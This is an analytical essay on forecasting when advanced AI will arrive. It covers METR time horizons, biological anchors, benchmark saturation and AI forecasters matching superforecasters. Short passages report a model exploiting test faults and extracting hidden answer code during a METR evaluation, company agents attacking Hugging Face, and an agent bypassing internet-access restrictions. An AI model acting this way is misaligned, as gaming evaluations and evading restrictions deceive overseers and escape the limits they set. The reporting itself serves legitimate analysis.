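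Averages can hide this disagreement. Adamczewski found that researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. A pooled probability in between describes neither cluster. He therefore recommends always publishing the spread of opinion alongside the combined forecast.

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together since then. On LEAP's question about AI's impact, the gap between their averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a technology of the century rose from 38 to 53 percent. The two groups' AGI dates are now only three years apart, and superforecasters give the earlier one. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, experts gave a probability nine times as high as superforecasters did that Bostrom would affirm the existence of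 AGI by 2030. The public's average on the impact question hardly moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

Surveys still differ widely. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll described by Playtech, 66 percent of the 103 researchers said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Five months earlier, LEAP's median expert gave AGI only about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039, allowing for the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The Cybernews poll's looser definition and small sample probably explain much of the difference.

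The Cybernews researchers also disagreed about what is still missing. About 52 percent thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent that current methods are enough, and 26 percent that they might be. Because the researchers disagree about how much progress is still needed, faster progress on today's benchmarks could move all of their dates earlier without bringing them much closer together.

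## Dates derived from measured trends, and what breaks them

A forecaster can calculate an AI timeline from data instead of asking people for dates. She picks a measure of AI progress, estimates how fast it is growing and decides what level would count as arrival. If the measure now stands at H and doubles every d days, it will reach the level L in

d × log₂(L/H) days

The forecaster may then adjust for feedback, because AI that helps with AI research could make the measure grow faster. She can get the growth rate from past data, but not the level that counts as arrival, and there was little evidence about feedback until 2026.

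### Biological anchors

The most influential early model of this kind is the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She measured how much computation someone could afford to use to train an AI system, and she based the required amount on biology. According to Epoch AI, her main options for that amount included the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and all the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. Others started from the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the brain or the genome.

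These anchors ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² arithmetic operations. Cotra weighted each one, then estimated when that much computation would become affordable as hardware got cheaper, algorithms got more efficient and companies spent more. The resulting probability of transformative AI was 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100.

Much of this spread comes from not knowing how much computation is required, so better data on chip prices would hardly narrow it. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, it would take 40 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest, even if spending could keep pace.

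In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2077. She did so partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative AI, and partly because she now thought scaling up deep learning was more likely to be enough. Neither reason was a new measurement of the trend. Sarma and colleagues also cite later work that put newer data on computing and algorithms into such models and got central dates around 2030. Within about five years, the same approach had given medians of roughly 2050, 2040 and 2030.

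Other measures give very different dates. A model of when people could copy a human brain in software had a median date of 2064. Another counted how many times the world economy had doubled between past transformations, and its median fell after 2100. Epoch AI's staff gave biological anchors half the weight among five models, and the combination had a median of 2089 and an 80% interval from 2032 to 3022. Epoch AI warns that such results depend heavily on the weights, and even more on how the models are combined.

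### From METR's time horizon to a date

Many forecasters now use METR's time horizon instead. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and treats the time they take as a measure of each task's difficulty. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

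The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can do, not how long it works. The system also doesn't have an even chance of success on each task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

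In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best systems had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, and AI will have arrived when the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The table shows how long this would take at each rate, and how long it would take if the required level were a month or three years instead.

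| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days a doubling | At 196 days a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years (early 2027) | 1.8 years (early 2028) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years (late 2027) | 3.7 years (about the start of 2030) |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years (spring 2028) | 4.6 years (late 2030) |

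Because the growth is exponential, the date is not very sensitive to the required horizon. Raising it from a month to three years, a factor of 36, delays arrival by 1.3 years at the faster rate and 2.8 years at the slower one. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 would add about seven months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower, because the horizon at 80 percent had reached about three hours by April 2026, which leaves 9.4 doublings to a working year instead of seven.

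The slower rate has recently been a poor guide. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

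### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project builds on the same measure, which it has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Its model extends the time horizon to the point where AI could do all the coding at an AI company. It then estimates how much this would speed up research, and how soon that research would produce systems better than the best human researchers. The date depends on how fast the horizon grows, how long it must be to automate coding, and how much AI speeds up research along the way.

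The third of these inputs, the research speed-up, helps explain two changes in the project's dates. The dates had moved later by January 2026, after the project lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research. They moved earlier again in November, after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled.

The project converted METR's estimate into a speed-up of about 1.7. One way to get that number is to attribute 80 percent of the increase in pace to AI. Without AI, the pace would then have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level instead of doubling, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. If the remaining research would take four years without AI, a constant speed-up of 1.2 would shorten it to 3.3 years, and a constant speed-up of 1.7 would shorten it to 2.4 years. The effect is larger in the project's model because the speed-up grows as AI improves.

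None of these revisions came from learning what horizon is enough to automate coding. The project had to assume that level in 2025 and still does.

### Which level is enough

METR gives several reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not do every eight-hour job. The human times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on a first day, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while real jobs often involve other people and goals that are hard to measure. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

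METR expects the time horizon to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work. If AI's horizon for some essential kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software, it will need another 6.6 doublings to catch up. At the two rates above, this would take 1.6 or 3.6 years if the horizon for that work grows equally fast. If it grows more slowly, the delay could be much longer.

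Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that exceeds human performance in 80 percent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left. Forecasters therefore don't know what level a trend must reach. If AI needs new ideas for planning or understanding cause and effect, as some researchers think, extending the current trend may never produce the right date.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a small and biased sample. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, the horizons are too long but the doubling time is still correct. If it overestimates the times for long tasks by a larger factor than those for short ones, the measured growth is also too fast. In January 2026, METR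 had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so this second error is hard to rule out.

### When the measure stops working

To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. So the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

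METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 3.6 doublings apart, so uncertainty about the starting point alone could move a calculated date by 11 months at the faster growth rate or two years at the slower one. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the worked example starts at roughly that level.

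Changing the tasks can also change the trend. In January METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would bring the working-year date almost five months closer. METR considers the new set better but says the two sets probably measure slightly different trends. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

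Cheating caused a larger problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected the model exploiting faults in the tests or using methods that the tasks didn't allow more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated such attempts. Even at the faster growth rate, horizons would take more than a year to grow that much.

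### Saturated benchmarks

Other AI tests have similar problems. When researchers introduced the exam-question test MMLU in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them, a problem called saturation. A forecaster can't extend the trend past 100 percent, and scores on a harder test don't continue the old series.

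New tests keep appearing. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November that covers fields such as chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored only 12 percent. That leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but the test has no history of scores from which to estimate a growth rate. By the time it has that history, the best models may be close to the maximum.

High scores can also have causes other than general ability. A model may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may have tuned it for a particular test. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test before. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on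 the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with special software, but 62.7 percent with the standard version. A forecaster who used only the first score would conclude that the test could no longer track progress, even though scores with the standard software still have room to rise.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Feedback would change the shape of the trend. Suppose the next doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Seven doublings would then take 1.3 years instead of 1.7. The pattern would have to break down before 2.4 years, when the horizon would become infinite. If each doubling instead took 10 percent more time than the one before, because research was getting harder, seven would take 2.3 years.

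METR's data up to March 2025 fitted steady exponential growth much better than the curve that feedback would produce, but this doesn't rule out feedback that began later or was too weak to detect. In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model in which even partial automation of research speeds up further progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, the model shows that, under a wide range of assumptions, it could take only a few years to get from AI that helps slightly with research to AI that can replace human researchers. The result depends heavily on how much of the research AI can take over, which nobody knows well.

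The best evidence of feedback so far comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It plotted test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones, and found that progress became about twice as fast around October 2025. Extra computing power didn't explain the change. New data, hiring or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought these couldn't explain why it had lasted.

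In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could explain the acceleration as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. That explanation doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons from the public report. Readers can check that progress sped up on tests that are easy to score, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the cause.

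Evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its AI agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI says people are still central to the research.

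Naam bases his criticism of the usual forecasts on figures like these. METR's chart had reached about 16 hours at 50 percent success by May, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

OpenAI's figures can support either view, depending on which success rate is used. A rough check is to fit METR's type of curve to the two groups of tasks, taking their lengths as three and six hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 55 minutes in March to 2 hours and 20 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon is about 15 minutes in both months. Two groups of tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, especially for tasks much shorter than either, but the calculation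 shows how agents can get much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether the gap between tests and real work is constant. If real tasks are always four to eight times harder than METR's, the forecast needs two or three more doublings, which delay the date by six to nine months at the faster rate. If the gap keeps growing, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's, and the delay grows with each remaining doubling.

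METR's newest tests suggest that the gap depends on the kind of work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that AI is weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

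AI that can code and run experiments could speed up research considerably even if it can't choose what to study. The speed-up is limited by how much of the research people still have to do and how long it takes them. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because AI companies may need it just to maintain their current pace as research gets harder.

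### Pauses and limits on growth

People can also decide to slow down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

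In September OpenAI paused training again after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A two-week pause is short compared with the years in the worked example, but an open-ended one could delay every date in it, and past growth rates can't be used to predict how long it would last.

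If a company cancels a release and keeps its best model private, public test scores may appear to level off while AI inside the company continues to improve. As a result, forecasts of when advanced AI will be released can be too early, and forecasts of when companies will have it internally can be too late.

Growth could also slow without anyone choosing to stop. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs in early 2026 at between $100 million and $1 billion. At constant prices, a $1 billion run that used five times as much computation each year would cost $625 billion after four years. Cheaper chips would reduce this, but companies can't raise their spending at that rate for long. Sarma and colleagues also cite estimates that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, AI companies will have used up the available high-quality public text written by people. More efficient methods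 and AI-generated text may make up for the shortage, but a forecaster who extends the old trend is assuming that they will.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change what people do. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate and predicted that this would continue. Chip companies then used his prediction, known as Moore's law, to plan their research and investment, since any company that fell behind the predicted rate would lose to its competitors. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law held for so long partly because companies worked to make it come true.

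METR's chart may be having a similar effect. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying the chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies competing for the longest horizon. It also says companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to keep the line rising. They would probably have spent much of this without the chart, so its effect is hard to measure.

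People may also act on a forecast in ways that stop it from coming true. If a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 leads governments or companies to slow development, and superintelligence arrives in 2032, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without the slowdown. For its November dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. This makes the forecast clearer but harder to score, since nobody can observe the outcome it describes if a slowdown occurs.

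### Measuring progress close to arrival

Forecasting should get easier in some ways as advanced AI approaches. With fewer doublings left, an error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date less, as the formula for errors in cost forecasts also implies. If each doubling could take anywhere from 89 to 196 days, the date is uncertain by about two years when seven doublings remain and by about seven months when two remain. Companies will also have more data on what AI does in their own research, which is closer than test scores to the event forecasters care about.

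The tests are likely to get harder to run. Timing a person on a 2,000-hour task takes a year of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it will have grown 17-fold by the time that person finishes. Timing one person on each of 30 such tasks would take 30 years of skilled work. METR will therefore have to estimate human times for the longest tasks, as it already does for most tasks above eight hours.

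In September, METR (2026) took up a more direct question, whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. To help judge this, it evaluated the company's Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. METR had access for ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved. A later study inside Anthropic went much deeper, but some of its most important evidence isn't public. When advanced AI is close, the people with the best information may be company staff and a few outside evaluators who aren't free to publish all of it.

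Even good measurements near the end would give a narrow range of dates only to a forecaster who knew the required level.

Sarma and colleagues rank the available signals by how robust they are.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power used for AI | High | Computing power is necessary but may not be enough |
| Investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational |
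| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters may be biased |
| Continued gains from more computing power and data | Medium | New methods or tests may break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and it is unclear how quickly people will adopt AI |

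The ratings measure each signal's consistency and independence, not how well it predicts a date. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is the most doubtful, because many forecasters watch the same charts and so aren't independent. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later and then earlier again within a year. Investment has a similar problem, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, since the companies that spend the most are often the ones that predict the earliest dates. Growth in computing power is the easiest of the highly rated signals to measure, but turning it into a date requires knowing how much computing power advanced AI would need, and the biological anchors estimates of that amount span 28 orders of magnitude.

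## Predicting when AI systems will match skilled human forecasters

Researchers can score people and AI systems on the same scale, so the level AI systems must reach to match the best human forecasters is known. A prediction of when they will reach it is also a second-order forecast, meaning a forecast about forecasting. Several people and groups gave dates in 2025 and early 2026, and there is now enough evidence to check them.

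### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict real events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe it in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks the institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so the answers can't be in any model's training data.

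Software writes half of the questions from databases on subjects such as prices, conflicts and sports records. One question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One of these questions was whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

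The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered questions in July 2024. Most newer models have not answered those questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. For market questions, it judges difficulty by how accurate the market was. For database questions, it uses a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill separately. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the old one by 0.02 on later questions. The new model is then about 0.01 behind the superforecasters. Any error in either comparison carries over into this result.

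In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25. The general public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place from second, behind the superforecasters, a year earlier.

### Dates for parity

The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so a gap of 0.020 would take about 15 months to close. Bastani and colleagues fitted a line to the data and projected that models would reach the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. That interval was 25 months wide for an event about 13 months away, even though the target was a known number and progress had been steady.

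Separate lines for the two kinds of question gave earlier dates, June 2026 for database questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates can be earlier than the overall one because different models led on each kind, while a high overall score requires one model to do well on both. The market line was suspect because the institute had included the market's forecast in the prompt, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's forecasts, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of them.

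On a podcast, the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one to two. Bastani and colleagues thought their data favoured Cowen's guess, but warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close.

The institute asked the LEAP panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, and published the answers in February 2026. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. All three were later than the date from the fitted line, which the institute had published four months earlier.

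Many panellists also doubted that the milestone would mean much. They noted that AI does well where data are plentiful, as in finance, sport and weather, and worse on political questions where data are sparse. One pointed out that the institute tests many systems every two weeks, so a system would eventually pass the mark by luck. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI", because it depends on restraint and good calibration across many odd kinds of question.

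### The claim of parity

In July 2026 Scott Alexander declared that *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Part of his evidence came from start-up founders who told him about their profits. One said their AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are poor evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are in general, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

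The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

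The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind them by chance 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. These results are consistent with the systems being as accurate as the superforecasters, but don't show that they are. A test with fewer questions would have a larger margin of error, so more systems would count as indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

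The superforecasters still ranked first overall in early July, according to the AI forecasting company Lightning Rod. They scored 69.3 on a newer scale where 50 is no better than a coin toss and 100 is perfect, and Lightning Rod's own system came fourth with 67.7. But AI systems had matched them on database questions in May, and in July Cassi's system became the first model to rank above them on market questions.

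### Objections to the comparison

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. AI systems keep improving, while the human score they are compared with dates from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, and the research project the company is named after found that teams forecast better than individuals. They may also have improved since 2024, for example by using AI themselves. The institute acknowledges that its statistical link to the 2024 score becomes less reliable over time.

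As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post pointed out, the comparison set a single model against the median of a crowd. This favoured the humans, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. It matters less for systems like Cassi's, which combine several models. Nobody has measured whether the remaining advantages on each side cancel out.

Good Judgment also complained that the institute's July post didn't discuss the copying of market prices. An analyst writing as Dominus (2026) examined the issue in August, when ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the market price they were given. None had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The results therefore don't show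 that either predicts these questions better than the market, and a system could rank very high just by repeating the price.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that superforecasters add something. The AI system in that test did about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters did better, and that they put the chance of the September 2025 cut at 100 percent beforehand, while the market put it in the low 90s. But moving from 92 to 100 percent on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.006, while being wrong at 100 percent adds a full point of error. A couple of years of interest-rate decisions are too few to show that such confidence improves accuracy overall.

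### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a contest without a frozen baseline. It pays professional forecasters (Pros), chosen for their record on the site, to answer some of the same new questions as AI bots. In spring 2026 ten Pros answered 99 shared questions. They had three days for each and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

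100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
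| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result and the p-value from which its interval here is calculated. The two 2026 results are stronger evidence of parity than the p-values from ForecastBench. The spring interval is consistent with a small lead by the Pros, but not with one as large as their average lead in any earlier contest. At the lower end of that interval, the bots would typically have assigned the actual outcome about 5 percent less probability than the Pros did.

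In spring, nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot, but by summer only four did. In spring, the Pros' team forecast was better than the bots' on 64 percent of questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly level.

Good Judgment had pointed out that the Pros led every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", which was true of the four contests with published results at the time. Metaculus did not publish the spring result until September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The Pros were answering current questions and could work together, so two of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench do not apply to that result.

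In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Winning one cup is partly luck, but this result fits the others. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*).

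### Did the parity forecast come true?

By the middle of 2026, the best AI systems were probably about as good as skilled human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. That is a few months before the forecast's central date of November and well inside its interval. Cowen's guess was also right. Silver's timeline was far too long, unless he had a much harder kind of forecasting in mind.

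There are still grounds to doubt that AI systems have matched superforecasters. The fitted line gave the date when the best AI score would equal the superforecasters' score, while the July announcement used the easier standard of being statistically indistinguishable. The 2025 trend also came from language models with simple prompts and no access to news, whereas the systems that caught up could search for information and combine several models. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best bot with a simple standard prompt came 18th. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for the autumn of 2026, which would be a more direct test than the link to 2024. People disagree about whether AI has reached even this numerical target, and most definitions of AGI are much vaguer.

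The LEAP medians look too late, although the panel was predicting when AI would beat the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them. If the superforecasters are clearly ahead again in the next round, 2028 could still be a good answer.

Extending a trend worked better here than the panel's judgement, but only because the institute's trend happened to continue. When Metaculus reported its results for April to June 2025, it saw "no clear trend emerging". A straight line through its first four scores falls by about 3.5 points a quarter and would have put the bots about 30 points behind by early 2026, but they were only about one point behind. A forecaster in October 2025 could have looked at either series and could not have told from the numbers alone which one to trust.

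### How much better could any forecaster be?

AI systems might stop improving at forecasting once they match the best people, if those people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Daniel Reeves has argued for this view, citing a 2010 study he published with Goel and colleagues. In that study, prediction markets' typical error on sports results and films' box-office takings was only 3 to 6 percent smaller than that of simple statistical models. If a crowd with money at stake can barely improve on a simple formula, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

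Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that 3 to 6 percent is a bigger gain than it sounds. For American football, a model that used each team's win-loss record improved on one that used only which team was at home. The market improved on the better model by half as much again. For films, the simple model already used the number of screens showing each film and how often people searched for it online, so it could tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

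Alexander also thinks sport is unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The best market's typical error was still only slightly smaller than the simple model's, at 13.0 points against 13.5. Alexander isn't convinced, because forecasters have done better on political questions. The markets' Brier score on the sports data was 0.04 better than guessing 50 percent every time, while the Metaculus Pros' score was 0.13 better. People have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty from those questions as the sports result would suggest is possible.

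Alexander estimates where the limit might be using a scale on which GPT-4 scores about 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that AI improves on the best human forecasters by as much as some other advance improved on what came before. The last column converts his figures to Brier scores, assuming the AI is calibrated and the market's 50 percent forecast scores 0.25.

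| If AI's advantage over the best people is like | Ceiling | AI's average probability for an event that happens, when the market says 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets' advantage over simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| The star team Samotsvety's advantage over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Chess programs' advantage over human champions | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

Even a forecaster at the highest of these ceilings would remove only about a quarter of the uncertainty in a question where the market is evenly split. The figures are very rough. Alexander describes some of them as napkin maths that relied on AI, and the Samotsvety comparison uses the team's own account of its record. He still gives about 70 percent odds that AI forecasters will end up far ahead of the best human forecasters.

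Forecasts about AI may have more room for improvement. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He suggests that someone who fully understood AI could tell whether current methods will keep improving, and someone who fully understood economics could tell whether cheap AI will replace workers or make them more valuable. Almost all the uncertainty would then come from missing knowledge rather than from chance events, such as an asteroid destroying the AI industry.

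Human decisions are a more likely exception, as the training pauses of 2026 showed. A two-year pause would seldom change whether something happens by 2050, but it would make a forecast of the exact year wrong. So even if Alexander is right about his example, the date of human-level AI could be much harder to predict than whether it arrives by 2050. Skilled reasoning also wouldn't supply facts that nobody has found yet or that companies keep private.

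### Asking AI about AI

AI systems have matched people mostly on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus's contest questions resolve within months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Among human forecasters, near-term accuracy has been little help in judging whose long-term forecasts to believe, and no one has shown that it is more help with AI systems.

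AI forecasters, too, seem to be weak at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that in the summer the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Like the misses in the 2022 tournament, this may be part of one big mistake, which needn't happen again. Or the usual method may suit the subject badly. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions but would lead to repeated underestimates in a field that keeps changing fast.

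Changing the instructions doesn't seem to solve this. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that if you ask an AI to assume that advanced AI is coming soon, it raises all its AI-related probabilities without working out what would follow. About a year earlier, they had tested AI systems on conditional questions (what will happen if something else happens first), and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems were improving, but the researchers still thought them worse than the best superforecasters. This limits their use for planning as well as for predicting dates, since most policy questions are conditional.

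If researchers had a model that contained no information from after some past year, they could test long-range skill sooner with a hindcast, in which the model predicts events that have already happened. Forecasting companies already do this over short periods by giving their systems only old data. Over longer periods, hindcasts could show whether an AI can predict when inventions will arrive better than the people whose predictions failed. It is hard to ensure that no later information has leaked into the model.

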